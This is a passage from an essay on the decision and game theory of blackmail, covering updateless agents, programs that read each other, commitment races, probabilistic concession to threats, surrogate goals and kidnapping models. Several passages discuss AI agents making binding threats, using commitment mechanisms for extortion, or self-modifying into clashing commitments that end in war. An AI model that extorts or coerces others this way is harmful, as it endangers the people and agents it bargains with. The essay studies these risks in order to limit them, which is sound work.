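| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | silent | don't pay | baron 0, countess 0 |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | don't pay | baron −100, countess −100 |
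| Not-a-word | silent | silent | don't pay | baron 0, countess 0 |
| Blackmail | silent | reveal | pay | baron +10, countess −10 |

Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The baron can work out how the countess would respond to each tactic, and she accepts his choice as a fact she cannot influence. Armstrong points out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage. The agent has to accept the predictor's rule for filling the box and cannot make a counter-rule that the predictor has to accept.

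If the countess had this advantage, she could choose a policy of never paying, and the baron would have to take it as given. His best reply would be to stay silent, so both would get 0. The advantage is therefore worth 10 to whoever has it.

The blackmailer and his target can't both have the advantage of being updateless. Each would need to choose a policy by working out how the other would respond, while also accepting the other's policy as already settled. Armstrong wrote a pair of simple programs in which only the blackmailer, a baron, has the advantage. His program tries all four tactics against the target's program and keeps the most profitable. Her program takes his tactic as given and picks the best reply. If it doesn't have his tactic, it runs his program to find it. Both programs finish and predict each other correctly, but hers never calculates what he would have done if she were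 someone who doesn't pay.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this makes only "a Countess designed a particular way" vulnerable to blackmail. He argued that a countess could decide not to pay, whatever the baron does, and that if the baron's calculations then go wrong, that is his problem. Armstrong agreed that he had been listing the conditions under which blackmail works. He added that a countess who can decide to stop treating the baron's choice as fixed was never really treating it as fixed.

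The same method works in other games. In a sequel, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Armstrong gives the couple a prisoner's dilemma with a nuclear option. The baron can adopt the tactic of betraying the countess if she cooperates and nuking them both otherwise. If she takes this tactic as given, she cooperates and he betrays her.

One commenter on the first post asked what would stop the countess from committing to refuse if the baron blackmailed her, and then to reveal the affair herself. He would lose 100 by trying. But he might already have committed to blackmailing her no matter what. The commenter expected an arms race that ends when one side gives in or both are miserable.

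### Programs that read each other

Suppose the mayor and the crime boss each hand their decision to a program, and each program can read the other. The boss's program might always threaten, or it might threaten only if the mayor's program would pay. The mayor's program might always refuse, or it might refuse only if that would stop the threat, and otherwise pay.

| | Mayor's program always refuses | Mayor's program checks |
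|---|---|---|
| Boss's program always threatens | threat and refusal: boss −1, mayor −100 | threat and payment: boss +20, mayor −10 |
| Boss's program checks | no threat: boss 0, mayor 0 | the programs never halt |

If only one program checks what the other would do, the side whose program doesn't check wins. If neither checks, both sides lose. If both check, the boss's program runs the mayor's, which runs the boss's, and so on forever.

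The mayor's programmer could avoid the loop by writing her program to recognise the boss's checking program from its text, without running it, and refuse. When the boss's program then runs hers, it sees the refusal and makes no threat. But the boss's programmer could use the same trick. If his program recognises her checking program and threatens, hers will find that refusing does not stop the threat, and will pay. Since either side can use the trick, it gives targets no general advantage.

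An agent that can read another's program may still be unable to predict what it will do. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian jumping game in which one player tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Each robot can see the other's program. If both could predict each other in time, one would always match and the other would always avoid a match, which is impossible. So at least one robot cannot predict the other in time, even though it can read the whole program. Gibbard takes this argument from David Lewis and Jane Richardson, and concludes that for every possible algorithm there is a more powerful one.

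Despite this, programs that read each other can sometimes do very well. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how they can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The simplest method is for each program to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This is because one can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, this guarantees that such a proof exists.

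FairBot works because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and each only needs assurance that the other will cooperate. The mayor and the boss want different outcomes, since she wants him to leave her alone and he wants her to pay.

Letting them read each other's programs does not settle this disagreement. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that if two actions are best replies to each other in an ordinary game, then two programs that ignore their input and always take those actions are also best replies to each other. In the mayor's case, one such pair is "always threaten" and "always pay". If the boss replaced his program, he would lose his 20, and if the mayor replaced hers with one that refuses, she would lose 100 instead of 10. Another pair is "never threaten" and "always refuse". Neither of them could do better by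 changing only their own program there either, so both outcomes are stable.

Giving agents better access to each other's programs may even make things worse. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises work by Kovarik and colleagues on agents that can simulate each other at a cost. Simulation can lead to cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave the agents worse off by making new threats possible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly warns that if we give AI agents a way to make binding promises so that they can trust each other, they may also be able to use it for extortion.

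### The symmetry argument

The mayor ignores the boss's policy because the boss could otherwise exploit her. If she pays anyone who threatens everyone, he gains by threatening everyone, but if she refuses whatever his policy is, his best reply is to leave her alone.

But the boss can reason the same way. If he spares anyone who refuses every blackmailer, his target gains by refusing them all. If he threatens her whatever her policy is, her best reply is to pay. So any reason she has for ignoring his policy also gives him a reason to ignore hers. If both act on it, he threatens, she refuses, and they get the worst result in the table.

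Philosophers noticed this problem before FDT existed. Gibbard was replying to Edward McClennen, who had attacked game theory's standard assumption that a rational player expects a rational opponent to foresee what she will do. McClennen thought this assumption would lead players to act as if they moved first and their opponents responded to what they saw. Both philosophers considered that a terrible way to choose. In Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, drivers who chose this way would both go straight and crash.

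Gibbard thought the standard assumption does not have this consequence. A driver may reasonably think, "If I am going to drive straight on, he expects me to." But it doesn't follow that if she were to drive straight on, he would expect it and swerve. If swerving is in fact the rational choice, he expects her to swerve, and she would only prove him wrong by driving on.

He contrasts two tests for a policy. The bad one scores each policy by how well it does against the other player's best reply to it. For the mayor, refusing gets 0 because the boss's best reply is to leave her alone, and paying gets −10, so she refuses. For the boss, threatening gets 20 because the mayor's best reply is to pay, and not threatening gets 0, so he threatens. As a result, she loses 100 and he loses 1.

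A policy passes the standard test if the player couldn't do better by switching to another while the opponent's reply stays the same. Refusing passes, because if the boss is leaving the mayor alone, she would gain nothing by switching to paying. Paying also passes, because if he is threatening her, switching to refusing would leave her 90 worse off. The test rules out the combination of threat and refusal, but it doesn't determine which of the other two outcomes the mayor should expect.

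A defender of FDT would say that Gibbard's "if I were to" sentence is sometimes true. If one driver predicts how the other decides and swerves whenever he predicts that she won't, he would have swerved if she had been the sort to drive on. But this requires him to adapt to her policy. If he ignores her policy for the same reason she ignores his, the sentence is false for both of them.

Blackmail also differs from Chicken in a way that hurts the target. A driver who goes straight gains whenever the other driver swerves, even if he decided to swerve for reasons unrelated to her, but a mayor who refuses gains only if refusing prevents the threat. Refusing is therefore never better than paying against a boss who decided independently. The boss gains 20 by threatening any mayor who would pay, whatever her reasons for paying. An updateless mayor's case for refusing gets weaker as more blackmailers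 are updateless and threaten everyone.

### Commitment races

If each side wants the other to adapt, each has a reason to commit early. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this could go wrong among agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in and who won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation to refuse.

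Kokotajlo's "first" refers to what each agent has learned when it chooses, not to clock time. Agents learn about each other as they think, and an agent of this kind yields to any commitment it knows about by the time it chooses. Suppose the mayor thinks hard about the crime boss, works out that he would threaten her regardless, and so decides to pay. If he foresees this, he has won before sending a threat. She would have done better to settle on refusing before thinking about him. He has the same reason to settle on threatening before thinking about her, so each wants to decide while knowing as little as possible about the other.

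Commitments made in a hurry may clash even if everyone means well. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to resist and punish bullies after only a little thought about game theory. They use different well-known definitions of a fair deal. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When the systems meet many years later, one makes a request it considers reasonable, the other considers it bullying, and they end up at war.

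Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make such foolish commitments, because they may have to commit before they are wise enough to do it well. Humans have some protection because we are bad at committing ourselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't bind herself to do it. An AI system might be able to bind itself by changing its code. Still, Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

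Being updateless prevents some of these mistakes. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, grants that an updateless agent need not commit to a bad policy just because it hasn't thought of a better one. It can keep thinking and later do what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted. But it still won't let its demands depend on the other side's if that would weaken its bargaining position. When two such agents meet, DiGiovanni argues, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's move. The more each expected the other to swerve, the more reason it has to drive on, and they may have started with different expectations.

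For example, suppose the mayor believed at the outset that only 3% of blackmailers would threaten her regardless, and that the rest would perfectly predict her answer. She would lose 3 on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so she refuses. The boss believed that 20% of mayors were adaptable, so he threatens everyone. When they meet, she loses 100 and he loses 1. Both beliefs could have been accurate, since hers was about blackmailers in general and his was about mayors in general. DiGiovanni stresses that a clash can be bad for everyone in hindsight even though each side chose the best policy given what it knew.

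Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent wouldn't be afraid to learn things. It can respond to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted, so new information can't hurt it unless someone punishes it for knowing. This is a fair correction, but the bargaining problem remains. An agent that learns the other side's policy must still decide whether to act on it. The other side can exploit an agent that does, but the two may clash if it doesn't. Learning everything first and deciding later which facts to use doesn't avoid this choice, because the later decision must also either depend on the other side's policy or not.

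### Reasons to expect refusal to win

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only among agents who respond foolishly to anyone who appears committed. Agents would gain nothing by rushing to commit if others didn't reward early commitments. He is especially suspicious of arguments in which the less capable reasoner comes out ahead, as when a program that always threatens beats one that checks. He thinks agents in a bargaining game should make unfair demands unprofitable by rejecting them with a certain probability.

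DiGiovanni replies that this works only if the other side adapts to it or independently adopts the same rule. A target who ignores the threatener's policy in order to avoid exploitation shouldn't be very confident that the threatener won't ignore the target's policy too. Following the same decision theory doesn't help much, because the two may still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or start with different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet. So an agent that decides to be fair may learn little from that decision about what the other will do.

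Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock. The post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* offers a similar reply to this argument. It imagines a player who nukes rocks on purpose, so that his victims can't escape by turning into rocks. He accepts the occasional loss to keep the others convinced that surrender is their best option. This player seems to fall under Yudkowsky's exception for opponents who punish certain ways of deciding, but such opponents don't have to be spiteful. The updateless crime boss behaves the same way because he expects to gain from it.

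Yudkowsky has since agreed that there is a basic problem here that he doesn't know how to solve. He says he was describing what a solution would have to look like, and that he hasn't derived one from first principles. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory.

The symmetry argument is about the structure of the problem, but real threateners and targets rarely have the same amount to lose. A threatener who ignores the target's policy has to carry out his threats against everyone who refuses. The crime boss loses little by doing this, but others would lose a great deal. If the baron blackmailed 100 countesses whatever their policies, he would lose money if ten or more refused. An updateless blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail would threaten everyone only if she were almost certain that they would all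 adapt.

Targets may also be able to cooperate. Every countess benefits if the others refuse, so a league of ten who refuse together could protect all 100 from the baron. The crime boss's victims would need a league of 96. Threateners have a common interest too, since each one who punishes a refuser makes refusal look more dangerous to the other threateners' victims. But they compete for the same victims' money, so they may find it harder to cooperate.

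There are other reasons to hope that extreme demands will be rare. DiGiovanni expects them to be less common than fair ones because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand. Kokotajlo has also become more hopeful, pointing out that bullying is worthwhile only if enough of one's opponents are cowards, while many people have learned or inherited a habit of resisting exploitation, and AI systems might acquire one too. These are reasons to expect that threateners won't often ignore how their targets would respond, but nobody has shown that they apply in every case. A threatener with little to lose, facing frightened targets who cannot coordinate, may still do quite well by ignoring how they would respond.

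### Limiting the damage

Even if there is no general way to make one side yield, the two sides might agree to make their clashes less harmful. One proposal is a public registry where commitments become binding only after a delay. Suppose two drivers register "I will drive straight on" a second apart. Before the delay ends, the later driver can register that she will withdraw her commitment unless the earlier one withdraws his, so they don't crash. The registry works only if people find it hard to make believable commitments anywhere else. It also still rewards whoever registers first, so it would protect a mayor only if the mayor registered before the crime boss.

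Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave both sides better off however they would have played. They consider three kinds of promise that observers can check afterwards. Players can promise not to use certain actions. They can announce moves in a "token game", which has no consequences of its own, and promise to act in the real game according to the result. Or, if they can credibly reveal how they would have played by default, they can promise to base their actions on that default.

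*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) applies the second method to a version of Chicken. The players announce "swerve" or "dare" in a token game with the same structure as the original but better payoffs. If both announce "dare", they have promised to choose at random between crashing and both swerving. Some danger must remain, because a token game in which daring was safe would no longer have the structure of Chicken and might lead the players to choose differently. The guarantee depends on people playing games with the same structure in the same way.

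A related idea, meant specifically for threats, is the surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explains how to make an AI agent care about preventing something harmless as much as it cares about preventing a real harm. Suppose the mayor could make herself dread the publication of a silly limerick exactly as much as the publication of her secret. The crime boss could then threaten to publish the limerick instead. She would pay or refuse just as before, and he would gain or lose the same amount. But if she refused, only the limerick would appear and her career would survive.

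A surrogate goal doesn't settle whether the mayor should refuse. The paper describes it as an advantage that people can use surrogate goals without deciding which side has the stronger bargaining position. If the boss threatens everyone and the mayor refuses everyone, they still clash, but the clash does much less harm. The boss must also believe that she really has the new goal. If he ignores it and threatens to publish her secret as usual, it doesn't protect her.

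The crime boss may have a reason to ignore the mayor's surrogate goal. DiGiovanni raises this difficulty about one of Yudkowsky's proposals, in which two sides who disagree about what is fair take turns offering outcomes that are slightly worse for the other side and worse still for themselves, until they meet. He imagines an AI called Clippy that is confident its opponent, Friendly, would otherwise back down. If Clippy accepts the procedure, Friendly has less to fear from a disagreement and may demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to demand more than it otherwise would have, but Clippy would need a way to check what Friendly would have done. The crime boss has the same worry about a mayor who stands to lose only a little dignity over a limerick, so he will go along with her surrogate goal only if she can convince him that it won't make her refuse more often.

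## Giving in with a fixed probability

A surrogate goal makes each refusal less harmful. The target can also limit the damage by refusing less often, but still often enough that threateners can't expect to gain from making threats. Samin defends such a rule in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. He thinks the target should consider what the threatener is doing and what each side stands to gain or lose, but ignore how the threatener decides.

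### Unfair offers

Samin takes the rule from *Planecrash*, an online story by Yudkowsky in which children learn it by playing the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. With $10 to split, a CDT responder accepts $1, since $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers her $1. A responder who rejects everything below $5 gives him a reason to offer $5. But if he honestly thinks $4.99 is fair and offers that, they both get nothing.

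Suppose he offers $4 and would keep $6. If she accepts with probability p, he expects to get 6p. A fair offer would have got him $5, so the unfair one is worse for him if p is below 5/6. She therefore accepts slightly less than five times in six. The same reasoning covers lower offers:

| Offer | Proposer would keep | Highest safe chance of accepting | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
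| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

If the responder accepted at exactly these limits, the proposer would average $5 in every row and have no reason to prefer a fair offer. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggests accepting an offer of *q* dollars with probability (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01, which falls a little further below the limit as the offer gets worse.

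A commenter under Samin's post had thought of a harsher rule of accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer. Samin agrees that nobody could exploit this. But a player following it accepts an offer of $4 only 40% of the time, so both players get nothing more often than they need to.

The rule grew out of Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which proposed that an agent should accept less than a fair result only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Yudkowsky notes that this rules out giving in to blackmail, because a blackmailer who gets paid does better. Samin's rule instead has the target randomise whether she pays. The blackmailer still profits whenever she does, but on average he does worse than if he had left her alone.

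### The highest safe probability

Let G be what the threatener gains if the target complies, L what he loses if she refuses, and F what he would get without making a threat. If she complies with probability p, threatening gets him pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is less than F when

p < (F + L) / (G + L).

For the $4 offer, G is 6, L is 0 and F is 5, which gives 5/6.

Samin also applies the rule to a game of Chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −100 if they crash. Samin takes the fair result to be 2 each, which they can get on average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If one driver commits himself to going straight, the limit on the target's probability of swerving is (2 + 100) / (5 + 100), or just over 97%. If she swerves 97% of the time, he gets 1.85 on average, which is less than he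 would get from the coin toss. She loses about 4 on average, compared with 1 if she always swerved and 100 if she never did.

Samin does not work out a case of blackmail, but the formula applies to one directly. A blackmailer who makes no threat usually gets nothing, so F is 0 and the limit is L / (G + L), the same threshold above which a threat is worth making. These are the results for the threateners in earlier examples:

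| Threatener | Gains if target pays, loses if target refuses | Highest safe chance of paying | Target's average loss per threat | Loss from always paying | Loss from always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000, $1,000,000 | 99.9% | about $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Baron | 10, 100 | 91% | 18 | 10 | 100 |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million, $150 million | 60% | $120 million | $100 million | $150 million |
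| Alice | $1,000, $500 | 33% | $7,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Crime boss | 20, 1 | 4.8% | 96 | 10 | 100 |

The rule helps most where carrying out the threat would badly hurt the threatener. The baron from *The Blackmail Equation* would ruin himself along with the countess, so she can deter him by refusing only one time in eleven. The crime boss loses so little by publishing that the mayor has to refuse more than 95% of the time, and the rule is hardly better for her than always refusing.

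The crime boss would be easier to deter if his time were more valuable. If he could earn 5 from another racket in the time it takes to blackmail the mayor, F would be 5 and the limit would rise to 6/21, or about 29%. The mayor's average loss per threat would fall to 74.

### Ignoring how the threatener decides

A proposer may say that he has already bound himself to offer $4. Samin would still accept with a probability just under 5/6, because accepting more often in response to such commitments would give proposers a reason to make them. Samin also sees no reason why it should matter who committed first.

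Giving in with a fixed probability removes the reward for becoming unresponsive. If the crime boss hands the mayor's secret to a program that threatens her automatically, the program does as badly as he would. She no longer has to find out whether he was always unresponsive or made himself so, which required her to expose more than 95% of those who had made themselves unresponsive.

The target must still know that she is facing a threat. Samin makes an exception for natural boulders, and Yudkowsky makes a similar one for farmland. If a robot rejects every offer below $9, Yudkowsky would offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, provided he believed that somebody had designed it. But he wouldn't turn down a field's harvest because the field yields an "unfair" amount of grain. So the target can ignore how the threatener decides only once she knows that somebody is trying to influence her.

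People in experiments also seem to consider whether the proposer had a choice. Yudkowsky reports that responders are far more likely to accept $2 if they know that the experimenter didn't let the proposer offer more. He thinks this makes sense if people reject low offers in order to get better ones, since no policy of theirs could have raised this offer. Responders may also simply not blame a proposer who had no choice.

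If the threatener really is unresponsive, the rule increases the victim's average loss without preventing any threats. A countess loses 18 on average instead of 10 against a baron who blackmails every countess regardless of how she would respond. A mayor loses 96 instead of 10 against a crime boss of the same sort.

However, the rule reduces the harm from misjudging whether a threatener is responsive. Suppose some barons threaten everyone, and the rest correctly predict a countess's policy and threaten her only if they expect to profit. She does better by always refusing than by always paying if fewer than 10% of the barons threaten everyone. If she follows Samin's rule instead of always refusing, that limit rises to 55%. The limit rises from 0.1% to about 50% in Mechanical Blackmail, but only from 10% to 10.4% for the mayor.

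Threats sent by mistake also do less harm to people who follow Samin's rule. In Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer who wrongly threatened 0.09% of refusers cost each refuser $900 on average. The same error rate would cost people who follow the rule less than $2 each on average.

But the rule leaves the threatener only slightly worse off, so a few targets who give in more often can make threats profitable again. Yudkowsky considers a responder who has a 70% chance of accepting $3, which leaves the proposer with $4.90 on average. If more than 1 in 14 responders accept it 90% of the time instead, and the proposer can't tell who they are, he should offer everyone $3. If one countess in ten always pays, the others must lower their chance of paying from 91% to just under 90% to keep threats unprofitable. If one mayor in ten always pays, the crime boss will threaten every mayor he can't identify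 as a refuser, even if the other nine never pay.

### Unknown payoffs

To calculate the limit, the target has to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Suppose the countess thinks the baron would lose 100 by exposing the affair, but he is about to move abroad and would lose only 50. If she pays 91% of the time, he gains about 4.5 on average by threatening her. To deter him, she would have to pay less than 83% of the time, which would raise her average loss to 25. So a baron who expects her to follow the rule has a reason to exaggerate how much the scandal would hurt him.

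The threatener's loss is often hard to estimate because it includes the effect on his reputation. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, members of the mafia might gain respect by carrying out threats, though the effect on a threatener's reputation is probably bad in most cases. If the respect exactly made up for his other losses, L would be 0 and the target could never safely pay. If the respect was worth more, he would gain even when the target refused, so no probability of payment would deter him.

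Samin advises victims to refuse outright if they know nothing about the threatener's payoffs. A victim who knows a little can give in with a probability low enough that she is certain it doesn't encourage threats. This is consistent, but it means that a victim who gets a letter from a stranger should still follow the ordinary policy of refusal.

The calculation also has to cover everything the threatener might do next. A commenter imagines someone who opens with a terrible offer and improves it slightly after each rejection. If the responder treats every offer as a new one, she will probably accept a bad one before he reaches a fair one. Rejecting every later offer that is less than fair doesn't solve the problem, because he can propose keeping $9, which she accepts about half the time, and offer an even split if she refuses. He then averages $7 and she averages $3.

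Blackmailers can use the same trick. If the baron asks a second time before he publishes, and the countess decides afresh at random, he gets his money 99% of the time. The crime boss would have a better than even chance after fifteen requests. The target can avoid this by deciding once and sticking to the result however often the threatener asks. For ordinary bargaining, Samin suggests rejecting all early offers and randomising only when the other side makes its final offer. The commenter replies that people sometimes have honest reasons to return with a better offer, such as learning that the goods are worth more than they thought. Someone who always ignored such offers would miss good deals, but she can't always tell an honest offer from a bargaining tactic.

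### Deciding what is fair

In most cases of blackmail, the fair result is easy to identify, because the blackmailer is owed nothing. In bargaining, the fair result may be all the players disagree about. Suppose each player in the Ultimatum Game thinks they deserve $6 of the $10, and the proposer offers $4. The responder thinks the proposer deserves only $4 but is trying to keep $6, so she accepts less than two-thirds of the time. In the remaining games both get nothing, although neither is trying to cheat. They still do better than if she rejected every offer she considered unfair, which would leave them with nothing every time.

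The rule assumes that the target already has some idea of what is fair, and that assumption would be hard to drop. Rejecting $4 costs the responder $4, and she does it only to influence what people offer her, so her policy is itself a threat by the minimal definition. One commenter on the 2013 post called the punishment of unfair proposals "pure blackmail", though of a kind worth giving in to when complying costs nothing. A proposer who binds himself to offer $1 and a responder who binds herself to reject it are both trying to force the other to give in. She is insisting on an even split and he is not, so she needs some defence of even splits.

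Another commenter asks whether people should revise their idea of fairness if others keep rejecting it. Doing so lets others exploit them by deliberately rejecting reasonable offers. But if they don't revise it and their ideas are far apart, they may lose almost as much as if they never gave in. Samin replies that children who play together can learn from each other what is fair, but that an adult facing aliens probably shouldn't revise anything, and certainly not towards a lopsided split. Refusing to revise protects the adult from exploitation but doesn't prevent the repeated losses.

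### Checking the dice

The threatener also has to believe that the target will really randomise. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried this with his boss before a performance review. He said he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, with a 90% chance after an average rating, 70% after a poor one and 50% if the company put him on a formal improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

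The employee didn't show his boss the roll because he didn't want to reveal a bad result before he had found another job. He offered to publish a hash of the number that would generate the result, a code that hides the number but lets anyone check later that he hasn't changed it. His boss didn't think this was necessary. A hash wouldn't have been enough in a dispute with a blackmailer, because someone who picks her own number can try several until she finds one that would make her pay. The mayor could instead tie her decision to a public lottery held after the threat arrives, which neither side can control.

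Commenters were doubtful about using the method elsewhere. One thought it had worked because the employee ran a risk analysis team at a financial technology company, and that in most jobs it would permanently damage trust. Another saw no advantage over announcing that one will reject anything less than half, since that gives the other side the same reason to be fair, while random acceptance might tempt an optimist to make a low offer. The second commenter is right about the incentive, but a fixed threshold forfeits more value when the two sides honestly disagree.

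A commenter under Samin's post suggests that a record of past decisions could replace a public lottery. But if the rule allows frequent payment, a record takes a long time to become convincing. A countess who refuses each threat with probability 1/11 has a 39% chance of giving in to all of the first ten, and her record would then look the same as that of a countess who always pays.

The result of the countess's roll must also be unpredictable. If the baron could foresee it, he would threaten her only when she was going to pay. He would collect 10 each time and never have to expose anything, so she would do better to always refuse. The rule can therefore fail against the most accurate predictors, who are the easiest to deter by always refusing.

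Even if the lottery is fair and public, a CDT mayor who hasn't bound herself in advance will pay when the draw comes up "refuse". A crime boss who knows this will threaten her as if there were no lottery.

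## Kidnappers and extortionists: do they respond to refusal?

The mayor's lottery can deter only a threatener who knows that she uses one. Many threateners know much less about their targets. A gang that kidnaps travellers may have a good idea of how many families pay without knowing whether a particular family would. Such a gang will stop taking hostages if too few families pay, but no single family's policy makes much difference to it.

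### One refusal among many

The crime boss's program, which writes to 100 mayors, makes money unless at least 96 of them refuse. Suppose he knows how many would refuse, but not which ones. If at least 96 of the other mayors would refuse, no messages go out and the last mayor's policy doesn't matter. If exactly 95 would, her refusal makes the boss drop his plan, and she saves the 10 she would have paid. If fewer than 95 would, the message comes anyway and refusing leaves her 90 worse off than paying. So if she thinks only of herself and fewer than 96 others would refuse, she should refuse only if she is more than 90% sure that her refusal would stop the plan.

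A refusal that decides the matter is worth far more to the mayors as a group than to the mayor who refuses. It saves 95 mayors from losing 100 each and five from losing 10 each, a total of 9,550. A mayor who cared about all of them equally should therefore refuse if there is even a 1% chance that her refusal decides the matter. The mayors face a collective-action problem, because they would all gain if nearly all of them refused, but hardly any of them gains by refusing alone.

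Armstrong's example of such communal blackmail is the American plea bargain. One commenter under *Blackmail, continued* had seen estimates that over 90% of cases end in one, and thought the courts could not cope if all those defendants insisted on a trial. Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants and time for 100 trials. If 50 defendants reject their deals, prosecutors can try them all and ask for heavy sentences. If 500 do, prosecutors have to drop 400 cases or offer better terms. But the 51st defendant to refuse gets a heavy sentence and helps nobody. The commenter remembered reading about an attempt to organise defendants in one district to refuse together, and guessed that it had failed for this reason, but couldn't recall how it ended.

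The commenters disagreed about whether prosecutors respond to what defendants do. One argued that prosecutors threaten everyone because, once a defendant has insisted on a trial, prosecuting him on many charges takes little more work than prosecuting him on a few. Another replied that prosecutors do this because it works or because their bosses reward it, and that they would change if it stopped working. Both could be right, since a legal system might not respond to any one defendant but still change over the years in response to what most defendants do. None of the commenters had data on this.

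They also suggested that targets could cooperate by setting up a common fund, or by paying the target with the least to lose to refuse on everyone's behalf. A mayor about to retire, for instance, has less to lose from a scandal. Refusers could also try to make themselves recognisable, so that blackmailers would leave them alone even if they were a small minority. But a blackmailer who spares refusers gives payers a reason to refuse too, unless he can convince them that he knows who the real refusers are.

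A doctor in Finland described a milder case. Relatives of elderly patients often threaten to file complaints or go to the local newspaper unless the doctor moves the patient into a nursing home ahead of the queue. The doctor has never given in, and has suffered nothing worse than some badmouthing. But the threats continue, presumably because the relatives lose almost nothing by making them. For purely medical reasons, the doctor has occasionally made the decision the relatives wanted, and worries about the signal this sends. Someone who decides whether to threaten based on the average outcome will count such decisions as successes.

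### Selten's kidnapper

Formal models of kidnapping usually start with a kidnapper who knows much more than this. Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, set out a game between a kidnapper and his hostage's family, which Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate and extend. It goes as follows:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If he does, he demands a ransom D.
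2. The family offers an amount C, which can be anything from nothing to D.
3. The kidnapper may kill the hostage in anger. The chance of this is a × (1 − C/D), where a is a number between 0 and 1. It is zero if the family offers everything he asked for, and a if they offer nothing.
4. If he hasn't lost his temper, he decides calmly whether to take the money and release the hostage or to kill the hostage.
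5. The police catch him with probability q. If he has released the hostage, the family then gets its money back.

A kidnapper who keeps his temper always releases the hostage at the fourth step. Killing the hostage would bring him no ransom, and his penalty if caught would be at least as bad as if he had released the hostage. His threat therefore depends entirely on the chance that he will lose his temper.

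The family weighs the ransom against W, the loss it would suffer if the hostage died, expressed in money. It meets the demand in full as long as D is no higher than

a / (1 + a) × W / (1 − q).

If he asks for more, the family offers less, and he is more likely to lose his temper and get nothing. So he demands exactly this amount. For example, if a is 1/4, W is $1,000,000 and the police catch one kidnapper in five, he demands $250,000 and the family pays. Allowing for the chance of capture, the ransom is worth $200,000 to him. He goes ahead if being caught is less bad for him than losing $1,000,000, because a one-in-five chance of losing that much is an average loss of $200,000.

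In this model, better policing raises the ransom demand. If the police caught two kidnappers in five, the demand would rise to about $333,000, because the family would be more willing to hand over money it might get back. Even so, fewer people would become kidnappers, since anyone who stood to lose more than $500,000 by being caught would be deterred. Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the hostage survived. Catching more of the kidnappers who kill doesn't raise the demand, because it doesn't improve the family's chance of recovering a ransom. But if the police were better at catching kidnappers who release their hostages, killing might become the rational choice.

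Selten's kidnapper knows how much the family would pay and gains nothing from a failed demand, so he is fully responsive. He kidnaps because he can work out that the family will pay once he has the hostage. If the family could bind itself beforehand to offer nothing, he could only lose by kidnapping, so he wouldn't do it.

Committing to refuse is also much more likely to be worthwhile for this family than for the mayor. If the kidnapper took the hostage despite the family's commitment not to pay, there would be a one-in-four chance that he killed the hostage, an expected loss of $250,000. A family that pays expects to lose $200,000. By the condition for refusal, the commitment is worth making if it cuts the chance of a kidnapping by more than a fifth. For any value of a in the model, halving the chance would be enough. The mayor needs a cut of nine-tenths because the crime boss asks for far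 less than she would be willing to pay. Selten's kidnapper asks for as much as the family is willing to pay, so the family has little more to lose by refusing than by paying.

### When a pledge never to negotiate deters

Lapan and Sandler studied a government instead of a family, using a game that Sandler and Arce (2003) describe in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects the chance that a hostage-taking fails. The terrorists then decide whether to attempt one. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, or a successful attack followed by either concessions or a refusal.

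Let s be the chance that the terrorists manage to seize hostages and r the chance that the government then gives in. They attack if

s × [r × (value of a concession) + (1 − r) × (value of a refusal)] + (1 − s) × (value of a failed attack)

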